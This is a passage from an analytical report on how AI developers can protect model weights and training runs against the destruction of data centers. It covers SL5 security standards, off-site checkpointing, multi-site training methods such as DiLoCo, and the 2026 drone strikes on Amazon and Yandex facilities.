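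Later work has developed the top level. An essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a national sprint to reach it, and a cross-industry task force has drafted a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to let AI companies reach the level by 2028 or 2029. It lists availability as a goal alongside secrecy and integrity, which the 2024 report did not. Under the draft, all systems that touch the most sensitive weights must be in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility. A developer may have enclaves in several places but may not connect them directly by network. Anything larger than the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

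Couriers are slower than cables, but this hardly matters for a finished model, because a developer can send one drive to each enclave and never send another. The rule is much more awkward for a training run, whose state changes constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that it may make training across several sites infeasible. They also mention chips that erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. That is sensible where other copies exist, but without them, an explosion that trips the sensors could erase weights that had survived the blast.

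RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for secure inference data centers, which are purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and joins some of them with *data diodes*, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use *formal methods*, mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified, for the most critical components. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but it now says developers can already build these centers with proven technology. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

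The design aims to protect confidentiality and integrity, which is separate from keeping the service available. A related piece of work explicitly accepts reduced availability. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from a RAND engineer and a security consultant, settles on a data center with "delay-tolerant, intermittent" availability, no networking, custom-built systems and very few people on site. Such a data center would suit an analyst who can wait for an answer better than a dispatcher who needs one immediately.

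These choices both help and hurt a center's ability to survive an attack. Fixed software is easy to archive because there is only one version, and a site with few staff puts few lives at risk. But a small crew will take longer to repair damage, and custom parts may be hard to replace. Strong protection against spies also does not help the building withstand a strike. A government that wanted such a center to be available in a war would need at least two, far apart, each already holding the weights and enough accelerators to run them.

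### Estonia, Ukraine and Daejeon

States have faced the same custody problem with their own records. In 2017 Estonia, which borders Russia, agreed with Luxembourg to open the first "data embassy". Estonia keeps copies of essential databases, such as its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg government data center, so the records would survive if the servers at home were destroyed. The agreement gives the servers in Luxembourg protection similar to an embassy's, so the host may not access them without Estonia's permission.

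A treaty restrains a friendly host but would not stop foreign spies. That risk may be acceptable for population records. A developer could protect the weights of a leading model further by storing an encrypted copy abroad and keeping too few key shares in the host country for anyone there to decrypt it.

Ukraine acted much later. Its law kept government data out of the public cloud until parliament changed it on February 17, 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ministries then moved their data to data centers elsewhere in Europe, partly on suitcase-sized storage devices that Amazon supplied. By June, Amazon counted more than 10 petabytes of data, about 5,000 times the size of the trillion-parameter model. Microsoft reported that one of Russia's early cruise missile attacks targeted a government data center. The lack of legal permission had delayed Ukraine more than bandwidth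 had, and an AI developer that requires several signatures for each new copy could face a similar delay. It would do better to approve and test the emergency copies in peacetime.

On September 26, 2025, a battery fire, not an attack, struck the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon. Jennings-Trace (2025), in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, put the loss at more than 850 terabytes, with no backup. Most of it was civil servants' working files, and officials said the storage system was too large to copy elsewhere. It held as much data as 425 models of a trillion parameters each, so size would not keep a developer from backing up a single finished model. A developer is more likely to have no backup through simple oversight. Some customers of Amazon and Yandex also lost data in the 2026 attacks.

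한 (2026) reports in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, for ZDNet Korea, that since the fire the Korean government has regraded about 15,000 information systems by their effect on the public, because some that protect lives and property had been graded too low. It now requires backups and off-site copies. Systems in the top grade must be running again within an hour, which requires a duplicate system in another data center, while those in the lowest grade have three weeks.

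For 121 of the systems at Daejeon, the government will first set up continuous copying of the data to a center in Gongju, by mid-2027, and then add what is needed to run the servers there by 2028. This order makes sense because data are irreplaceable and quick to copy, while servers take time and money. But until 2028, a second disaster could still put those systems out of service even if their data survived. A developer that keeps its weights off-site but has no accelerators there faces the same risk. The Korean grades also suggest a way to decide which models should be restored fastest. A model that supports emergency services might justify keeping idle accelerators on standby, while an old chatbot can wait three weeks for a free server.

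AI companies have made few public promises about custody. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases, and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The company's reasons were research, users' attachment to particular models, and the safety and possible welfare of the models. The promise does not address war or set a minimum number of copies or sites. It is also guaranteed only while the company exists, and the company might not survive a very destructive attack.

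Anthropic described preserving models as a small, low-cost step. The cost of keeping them in service, however, grows roughly in proportion to the number served. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and did not promise to do the same for other models. Even in peacetime, then, a company with plenty of chips can afford to store all its models but keep only some in service.

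### How long a saved model is worth having

A stored model soon falls behind newer ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that pace holds, a model that has the top score when its developer puts it in storage will be 3 or 4 points behind the best model after three months and about 14 points behind after a year.

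A developer that lost every copy of its weights could still download an open-weight model for free and run it, provided that it still had accelerators. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average; a study it published in 2024 had put the gap at around a year. Open-weight models therefore probably match a leading model's benchmark scores three months to a year after its release, and a developer that lost its weights on release day would be set back by that much.

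Benchmarks don't measure everything that makes a particular model worth keeping. Customers have built software around the way it behaves, and its developer has tested it for dangerous behavior and knows where it fails. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a defense ministry that has spent a year approving an American model will be reluctant to replace it with one of them. Models that companies use internally and have not released are also further ahead of open-weight models than released ones are.

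Retraining also takes less compute over time. If methods improve two- to sixfold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects, a run that took 90 days would take 15 to 45 days a year later on the same chips. That helps only if the chips survive. After an attack that destroyed many of them, the old weights might remain the best model the developer could run for a long time, and their value would fall more slowly than Epoch AI's trend implies.

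A model becomes less worth stealing as it loses value, which eases the conflict between copies and secrecy. RAND observes that securing any one copy is pointless once a model is public. Much the same applies once open-weight models match everything that made it dangerous or profitable. A developer could therefore guard a new model with few copies and a high key threshold, then relax both as the model ages. It would end up with cheap copies of everything except its latest work in many places.

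This schedule fails for a model that can automate AI research. A three-month lead with such a model might be worth more, to both the developer and a thief, than everything the developer had built before. The model's weights would need the strictest secrecy and the surest survival at the same time, and the best arrangement the arithmetic allows is a large set of independent custodians with a high threshold.

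## Finishing a training run after its site is lost

A developer can copy a finished model once and leave the copy alone, but a model in training changes every few seconds, so any saved copy starts to go out of date immediately. The copy is also much larger. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter, so the training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the finished weights. Sending the training state over a 10-gigabit link takes about three hours.

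### What a checkpoint has to contain

Most of the extra size comes from the optimizer's two running averages for each weight. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps one average of the weight's recent gradients (how the model's error changes as the weight changes) and another of their squares. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, measured a 232-gigabyte checkpoint for a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. That is just under 12 bytes per parameter, which is consistent with a checkpoint that leaves out the two-byte working copy of each weight.

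The remaining items are tiny but necessary. Without a record of its position in the data, a resumed run could repeat some examples and skip others. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, adds the scaling history for 8-bit arithmetic to the items that Tao and colleagues list.

A checkpoint records the position in the training data but does not include the data. Microsoft's model went through 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its main phase. At four bytes each, those tokens would fill 120 terabytes and take more than a day to copy over a 10-gigabit link. Rebuilding the dataset from raw text is also slow, and Foreman warns that converting 2 trillion tokens a second time can use up a project's entire supercomputer allocation. The data rarely change, so the developer can send a copy to another city once, before the run starts.

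The replacement machines will probably differ from the old ones. Developers split a large model across many accelerators, and Foreman describes software that converts a checkpoint so that training can resume with a different split. Restoring the old efficiency is harder. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers tune the split closely to one cluster, and that even small changes can slow training, exhaust the GPUs' memory or leave some of them idle. A cluster with half as many chips may therefore run at less than half the speed until engineers retune the split.

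Confirming that a run has resumed correctly is also harder on new hardware. Microsoft AI checks its restarts by repeating some steps and comparing the results with the originals. It can reproduce a run bit for bit, but only on the same arrangement of hardware. On a different cluster the results will differ slightly, and engineers will have to judge whether the differences are harmless.

### How often to save

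Saving often slows the run down, and saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* derives the best compromise. Let *c* be the time that training stops for each save, *t* the time between saves and *F* the mean time between failures. A failure can come at any point between two saves, so on average it wipes out half an interval of work. The share of time lost is

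*c* / *t* + *t* / (2*F*)

Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*t* = √(2 × *c* × *F*)

Engineers know this as the Young-Daly rule, after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, a failure came about every three hours, or 11,000 seconds. Epoch AI estimates that each save took 2.5 seconds. The best interval between saves is then √(2 × 2.5 × 11,000), or about 235 seconds. Saving every four minutes would take about 1 percent of the run's time, and redoing work lost to failures would take about another 1 percent.

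The longer each save stops training, the longer the interval between saves should be. Foreman's 20-billion-parameter model stopped for 23.6 seconds when it wrote its checkpoint directly to shared storage, which at Meta's failure rate would mean saving every 12 minutes. Copying the state into ordinary memory first, then writing it to storage while training continues, cut the stop to 5.4 seconds and would bring the interval below six minutes. An early version of this background saving crashed the job because the writes competed with training traffic for the same network, so Foreman now limits how many machines write at once. The software also writes a completion marker last, so that nobody loads an incomplete checkpoint by mistake.

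The rule also works for off-site copies. Suppose a developer expects to lose its site once in 100 days, and starting an off-site copy stops training for five seconds. The best interval between copies is √(2 × 5 × 8,640,000), about 9,300 seconds or 2.6 hours. But 14 terabytes take about three hours to cross a 10-gigabit link, so the link limits how often the developer can send a copy. If it sends copies back to back, its latest complete copy will be three to six hours old when the site is lost, because a transfer that the attack cuts short is useless. With a 100-gigabit link, the copy would be roughly 20 to 40 minutes old. Storage is cheap by comparison. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a common cloud price, keeping one checkpoint costs less than $300 a month.

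### What the failure records cover

Developers have published a lot about how training runs fail, but nearly all of it concerns failures of single machines. Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days in 2024, or one for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. At that rate, Epoch AI calculates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes and a cluster of a million every 3 minutes, but it concludes that failures will not limit the size of training runs. If a run saved its state as fast as Meta's did, it would need about 70 million GPUs before it spent more effort on failures than on training. Keeping the saved state in the memory of neighboring GPUs would raise that limit to about 560 million.

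*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, puts the time between failures at that scale at 18 minutes. Restarting every GPU took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. Meta's solution is to divide the GPUs into *replicas*, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and when that replica returns, it fetches the current state from the others. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80 percent.

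In their work on restarts, Lao and colleagues report that a production job on 8,192 GPUs took 6.47 minutes to recover from each interruption, including 4.45 minutes to start the training software. At 16,000 GPUs, interruptions add up to more than an hour a day, which costs $86,000 at cloud prices.

The TrainMover system keeps a spare machine ready to take over. The spare runs practice training steps in isolation, using recorded messages in place of live ones from the other machines, and it prepares most of its network connections while the real run continues. When a machine fails, the spare loads the current state and replaces it, and the other machines change only their connections to the failed machine. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, training stopped for less than 30 seconds after an unexpected failure and less than 20 seconds for a planned replacement, compared with nearly 300 seconds for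 a conventional restart.

Lao and colleagues project that TrainMover would cut wasted GPU time by 55 percent on much larger clusters. That figure is less reliable than the measured downtimes because it assumes that the delay stays constant as the cluster grows, and because the paper is inconsistent about the scale. The abstract gives 64,000 GPUs, while the results give 128,000 and compare TrainMover with a version of itself that has no spare machine.

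All of these methods rely on failures being independent. Lao and colleagues keep one spare in their main comparison because two machines will very rarely fail at once. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning for copies held in memory. With three copies on different machines, fewer than one in a billion 60-day runs on 1,000 GPUs would lose all three. Epoch AI notes that its analysis leaves out fires, earthquakes and power outages, which could destroy all three copies at once and so call for checkpoints in remote storage.

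A developer cannot tell from the records how often to expect the loss of a whole site. Salpekar and colleagues classify 678 interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU memory caused 155 of them and cooling caused two, but the classification has no category for losing a building. No one could have predicted the military attacks on data centers in 2026 from peacetime statistics.

Spare machines and backups also tend to be close to the machines they protect. Foreman reserves 522 machines for a job that needs 512, and the spares belong to the same supercomputer. When one run went silent on a Friday night in May 2026, software detected the problem after 30 minutes, swapped a machine and restarted training without anyone's help. Microsoft AI saves its checkpoints to storage at the training data center so that they load quickly. This worked well for ordinary faults. The run on about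 8,000 GPUs spent 90 percent of its time on useful training and only 6.5 hours repeating lost work. For a run to survive an attack on the site, a developer with this arrangement would also have to send some checkpoints to another city.

At the prices Lao and colleagues use, 16,000 GPUs cost $1.44 million a day, so repeating sixty days of training would cost about $86 million, a thousand times the daily cost of ordinary interruptions.

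Some of the tools would help if the developer had warning. TrainMover replaced up to a third of a job's machines at once and paused training for only about six seconds, but the old machines had to be working to hand over their state. Few developers will have a second cluster ready on the same network, but a developer with a few hours' notice could still finish sending one last checkpoint.

### Losing the site on day 60

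Suppose a 100-day training run loses its site on day 60, and the developer needs 10 days to find another cluster, which is half as fast. With a fresh off-site checkpoint, the remaining 40 days of work take 80, and the run ends on about day 150. With no off-site checkpoint, the developer has to start over, which takes 200 days, and the run ends on day 270.

| Newest checkpoint off site | Work to repeat | Run ends on |
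|---|---|---|
| A few hours old | Less than a day | About day 150 |
| Ten days old | 10 days | Day 170 |
| None | 60 days | Day 270 |

Each day of lost work takes two days to redo on the slower cluster. A developer that expects slower replacement hardware therefore has more reason to save checkpoints often.

The checkpoint also lets the developer resume on whatever cluster is free and move to a faster one later. Suppose a full-speed cluster becomes available on day 90. By then, the run has spent 20 days on the slow cluster and completed the equivalent of 10 full-speed days of work, so it finishes on day 120. If the developer had left the run idle until day 90, it would have finished on day 130. Whether any cluster is free depends on the country's spare capacity.

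Losing a short run wastes less work. The overhead in Microsoft AI's run came to 51 hours, a tenth of the total, which implies that pre-training (the main stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text) lasted about three weeks. If the site and every checkpoint had been destroyed on the last day, an equally fast cluster could have repeated the work in another three weeks. Long runs on the largest clusters most need off-site checkpoints, and it is also hardest to find another cluster to finish them.

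### Training one model at several sites

A developer could avoid the search for a new cluster by training at several sites from the start, so that the others continue when one is lost. Ordinary training makes this difficult because all the accelerators combine their results after every step. In the Google DeepMind blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) estimates that ordinary training across eight data centers would need links of 198 gigabits per second.

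Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, greatly reduced the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps before communicating with the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights. If a weight starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another, the average change is −0.08. A second optimizer updates the starting weights using that average and momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues from the result. In experiments with eight groups of chips and models of up to 400 million parameters, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

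A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids bursts of traffic. But the sites still have to stay synchronized, so one that slows down or fails can delay all the others.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. Each group of chips, called a *learner*, trains without waiting for the others. A coordinating program on ordinary processors collects one piece of the model at a time from whichever learners respond, merges their versions of it and sends the result back. In most of the tests, the program needed only one learner to respond, though it waited briefly for others if there was time. Learners that have processed more data since the last merge are given more weight.

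The design was tested in a simulation in which each chip failed about once a year. The table gives the share of the cluster's time that went to useful training.

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Ordinary training, continues without the failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
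| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Douillard's blog post compares 88 percent for eight learners with 27 percent for conventional training. The fairer baseline is 58 percent, because large developers already have software that can drop failed chips and continue training.

The loss in quality was small. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners, under the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training with no failures. Splitting the work among sixteen learners lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's score on the image tests from 38.2 to 33.6, though Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more data to reduce the gap.

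Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, from the Midwest to the West, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in a single data center. According to the blog post, conventional training over the same distances was more than 20 times slower. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since nobody would attempt conventional training at that scale without reserving much more bandwidth.

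Other groups have trained larger models with less control over the hardware. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 machines at a time across three continents, with contributors joining and leaving during the run. Covenant-72B (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens using machines connected over the internet, whose owners did not have to trust one another.

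### When one of the sites drops out

When one learner disappears in Decoupled DiLoCo, the others keep training and the coordinator leaves the missing one out of the next merge. A learner that comes back after a long absence copies the weights and optimizer values from a healthy learner. It stores the updates that arrive during the transfer, applies them when the transfer finishes, and rejoins. Every learner has a complete copy of the model, so the surviving sites hold a very recent backup.

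If a site never comes back, the run continues more slowly. Suppose *M* equal sites share the work, one is lost for good with *R* days to go, and the developer still wants to train on all the data. The remaining sites work at (*M* − 1)/*M* of the old speed, so

delay = *R* / (*M* − 1)

In the 100-day case, *R* is 40. The run ends on day 140 with two sites, about day 113 with four and about day 106 with eight. Two sites are only slightly better than one site with good off-site checkpoints, which finished on day 150, because the developer avoids the 10-day search but still runs at half speed. Most of the benefit comes from spreading the work over more sites, which gives an attacker more targets but makes each loss much less damaging.

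The developer could also add replacement chips of a different kind. Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of Google's TPUs. The slowest learners ran 18 percent slower than the fastest, but the run matched the quality of one in which every learner waited for the slowest. In another experiment, they doubled the number of learners for part of a run, which cut training time by 25 percent. The same extra chips did not speed up ordinary training, because reorganizing the run and moving data took too much time.

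The coordinator is a weak point in an attack. It runs in several parts, one for each learner, and the design assumes that a learner's part keeps running when the learner fails. That assumption is sensible when a TPU breaks, because the coordinator runs on ordinary processors, which are more reliable. But if a learner and its part of the coordinator are in the same building, a strike could destroy both. The developer would have to keep the coordinator's parts elsewhere or go back to a checkpoint, which Douillard and colleagues retain as a fallback for extreme failures.

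Training at several sites also makes theft easier. Each learner needs the full model in readable form, so encryption does not help while the site is training. If each of eight sites has the 5 percent risk of theft assumed earlier, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is 34 percent. The draft SL5 standard bans network links between enclaves, so a developer that followed it could hardly use these methods.

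Salpekar and colleagues describe a compromise at Meta, which keeps each replica inside one building and spreads the replicas over several nearby ones. If one building were lost, the run could in principle continue from the complete copies in the others. Their tests covered the failure and recovery of replicas, but not the loss of a whole building. One attack could also reach several buildings on the same campus.

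### Reinforcement learning with scattered inference

After pre-training, developers put a model through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so it is easy to spread across sites. A remote site needs a recent copy of the weights and a list of tasks, and it sends back mostly text.

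Prime Intellect did this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors around the world generated attempts, and a central group of GPUs updated the weights. Sending out a new version took about 14 minutes, so the contributors worked with weights that were a few updates old. The finished model scored slightly higher in mathematics and programming than the one it started from. Sending out each version of a trillion-parameter model would take longer, at 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit link.

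Destroying a site that only generates attempts slows the run, because the trainer receives fewer of them. Losing the trainer's site stops the run, and the developer then needs an off-site checkpoint, as in pre-training, and somewhere to restart, even if the inference is spread over dozens of sites.

Developers can also divide reinforcement learning by subject. Microsoft AI trained three specialists from the same base model, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into a single model. Each specialist could be trained in a different city, so losing one city would erase only one specialist's progress. To resume a run after a crash, Microsoft AI sometimes uses self-distillation, which trains a model on answers from an earlier version of itself. An off-site archive of good answers, which takes up far less space than a checkpoint,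 might therefore preserve some of a lost run's progress.

### The distance from frontier runs

Multiplying a model's active parameters (those it uses for each token) by its training tokens gives a rough measure of the computation involved. By this measure, Microsoft AI's pre-training run, with 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, was about 210 times as large as Google's largest published comparison of quality, which used 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. It was about 13 times as large as Covenant-72B. Microsoft AI used only about 8,000 GPUs, while Meta has tested its system on 98,000.

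The failures were also milder than an attack would be. Douillard and colleagues trained on thousands of real chips and simulated millions. In their main simulations, chips failed independently and came back after a delay. According to the blog post, training also continued after entire learners were lost, but those learners came back too. An attack could permanently remove a site, along with its share of the training data and its part of the coordinator.

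Bandwidth might be a problem for larger models. The Google design exchanges the whole model once every 24 steps. Salpekar and colleagues report steps of about 20 seconds on Meta's large clusters. At that pace, training a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per weight would require sending 2 terabytes every eight minutes. That takes at least 33 gigabits per second, well above the 2 to 5 in Google's long-distance run. Compressing the updates to four bits per parameter, which worked in a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, would cut this to about 8 gigabits per second.

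Rejoining the run would take more bandwidth. To avoid delaying the other sites, a returning site would have to receive the weights and both optimizer averages, 12 terabytes in all, within the same eight minutes, which requires about 200 gigabits per second. A replacement for a permanently lost site would need the same bandwidth.

In April 2026 Douillard called the method practical for production-level training, but in July Lao and colleagues wrote that they knew of no asynchronous training system in production at scale. A developer could reasonably use several sites to shorten the delay after an attack, but it should keep sending checkpoints to a location where it does not train.

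## What attacks on Amazon and Yandex data centers destroyed

In 2026, two cloud companies each lost several data centers to drone attacks, a kind of loss that has no category in developers' records of failed training runs. In March, Iranian drones damaged data centers that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Both companies rent storage and computing to customers, so the buildings held mostly ordinary business data, but Yandex also used two of its three to train its language models.

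| | Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Yandex, Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Sites hit | Two in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March; a second Bahrain zone failed in April | Three of six data centers in four nights |
| Data lost | Whatever customers kept only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |
| Computing | Bahrain offline, UAE unreliable | Three AI supercomputers offline, undamaged according to Yandex |
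| Service | Most customers resumed in other regions | Key functions back in three weeks |
| Repairs | Unfinished after six months | Experts expected about six months |
| What saved data | Backups elsewhere, and time to copy | Backups, and equipment that survived |

### Fire, water and lost power in the Gulf

Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Bahrain and the UAE both hosted American bases and came under attack when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for hitting Amazon, citing the company's support for the US military.

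The first UAE zone lost power at about 4 p.m. Dubai time on March 1. Amazon told customers that objects had struck the data center and started a fire. The fire department then shut off power to the building and its generators, the technology news site The Stack reported. By the next afternoon, a second UAE zone was also failing. In Bahrain, a drone strike near one facility damaged it and cut its power.

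Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces notices in which Amazon listed structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires. Water can ruin equipment that neither the drone nor the fire touched. Backup generators can supply power when the grid fails, but they don't help when firefighters need the whole building switched off.

### Why losing two zones out of three was too much

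Amazon built S3, its main storage service, to survive the complete loss of one availability zone. According to Amazon's notice of March 2, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), S3 worked normally after the first zone lost power. Customers had high failure rates for storing and retrieving data only when a second zone also had problems.

A storage system can survive the loss of one zone but lose data when a second fails. Suppose a file consists of two numbers, 5 and 7. One zone stores the 5, another stores the 7 and the third stores their sum, 12. If the operator loses any one zone, it can work out the missing number from the other two, but if it loses two zones, it can't recover the file from the one number left. Real storage systems use more elaborate codes, but each has a limit on how many losses it can absorb. This scheme is cheaper because it stores only 1.5 times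 the original data, whereas surviving the loss of any two zones would take a full copy in all three.

Many databases accept a change only if a majority of zones confirm it, which prevents disconnected parts of a network from recording conflicting versions. A database spread across three zones therefore needs two to accept changes, and cannot do so with only one left, even if every machine in that zone works. Amazon's third UAE zone kept running in March, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two.

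The design was sensible for the accidents Amazon had in mind. If each zone were down one day in a thousand, independently of the others, two or more of the three would be down together about once in 900 years. The UAE region lost two zones within 23 hours, about four years after it opened. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* concludes that the simultaneous loss broke standard multi-zone recovery plans. It adds that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. A customer who had paid for storage across three zones could easily have thought that it already included a backup.

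The second failure also disrupted the AWS Management Console and the command-line tools, which customers needed to move their data out. Amazon made those tools a priority and rerouted network traffic around the damaged buildings. Engineers restored some of the service with software in two days, and by March 3 customers could store new files in the UAE and read them back. Full access to older files still depended on physical repairs because some of the data was on machines without power. Amazon was also limiting how many new virtual machines customers could start in the region.

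### How the repair estimates grew

Amazon's first estimates were much too short. Its notices about Bahrain show how quickly they changed.

| When | What Amazon told customers in Bahrain |
|---|---|
| March 2, early | Recovery would take many hours |
| March 2, later | Restoring power would take at least a day |
| March 3 | No expected date |
| After the second zone failed in April | Restoring normal operations would take several months |
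| September 15 | Amazon could not restore data held only in the region; next update in early 2027 |

This is not evidence of bad faith, since Amazon's staff had to repair power and cooling, coordinate with the authorities and check that the buildings were safe to enter while the war continued. But a developer with an interrupted training run has to decide what to do in the first few days, and the right choice depends on the repair time. In the imagined case, moving to slower chips made the new model about 50 days late, so waiting for the original site would have been better if the repair took less than 50 days. A developer that believed "at least a day" would have waited, and would still have been waiting six months later. It is safer to start looking for other accelerators immediately and stop if the power comes back.

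Amazon suspended billing in both regions and told customers to leave. The UAE region could still run some work normally, but not reliably enough for Amazon to recommend it. Bahrain was completely offline. It had kept running through March with one damaged zone, but Iranian drones struck again in April, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). Amazon later acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

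### What Amazon could not restore

The final assessment came on September 15. In the UAE, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers held only in the first zone to lose power. In Bahrain, it gave up on all data that customers held only in that region (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations describes the loss as data at two facilities, which understates the loss in Bahrain because that region had several zones.

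In September, Amazon was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones. One was the second zone to fail in March. Amazon had described the other as operating normally in March, so either the problems had spread or Amazon had since found more of them. Amazon also had not given up on recovering *regional* data, which services such as S3 spread across zones. The confirmed losses in the UAE were therefore limited to data that customers had stored only in the one zone that was lost.

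The time between strikes mattered a great deal. Bahrain's customers had weeks between the first damaged zone and the second. From the first days of March, Amazon had urged them to copy their data elsewhere, and most of them moved before the region went down. In the UAE the gap was less than a day. That was still long enough to copy a training state for a trillion-parameter model, which takes about three hours over a 10-gigabit link. A developer could have saved one last checkpoint, but only by treating the first strike as a warning and starting the transfer from a zone that still worked.

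Companies that had built their products on Amazon's passed along the same advice. On March 2 Red Hat, which runs business software in Amazon's data centers, told its UAE customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe (Red Hat, *AWS Outage*, 2026). The database company MongoDB was still helping customers relocate in May, when it was posting updates monthly (MongoDB, *Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). It also let customers extend the expiry dates of backups in the damaged region, presumably so that the backups would not expire while there was still a chance of reaching them.

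Most customers got their work running again in other Amazon regions. This was possible because Amazon has data centers on several continents and planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Moving the work did not restore the Gulf states' computing capacity. If a bank in Dubai now runs its systems in Frankfurt, its service is back, but the UAE still has fewer working machines. Amazon also reminded customers to consider *data residency*, the legal rules about which country data may be kept in, and these rules may have left some customers with nowhere to move.

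AI work would also have been harder to relocate than websites. Justin Copie, chief executive of the Amazon partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity already is, including for AI inference. Amazon can find the few ordinary processors an online shop needs in almost any region, but a developer that needs thousands of connected accelerators would have to compete for them with other AI companies.

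Amazon has committed to replacing the damaged infrastructure, but it would be rebuilding within reach of the same attacker. Martin notes that Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The UAE has revised its plans for a large AI campus.

### Four nights in Russia

Ukraine struck Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7. It hit the company's largest data center, in Kaluga, the following night, and another in Vladimir on the night of October 10. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that these are three of Yandex's six data centers. Martin describes the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

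Russians noticed the disruption at once. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) lists problems with ride-hailing, car sharing, food delivery, maps, email, banking and streaming. Government agencies and private firms that use Yandex's infrastructure also had trouble. A few days later, Ukraine hit another data center, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. An attack on an unfinished site can reduce a country's future capacity without interrupting services or destroying data.

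Yandex restored its services by moving them to machines that still worked, which took much less time than Amazon's repairs to its regions. On October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex announced that the key functions of all its services were working again, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026), a report in a Russian business daily. It had three undamaged data centers and was also using other companies' sites. Amazon's customers had done much the same when they moved to other regions. The Russian daily Kommersant cited experts who expected replacing Yandex's damaged equipment to take about six months.

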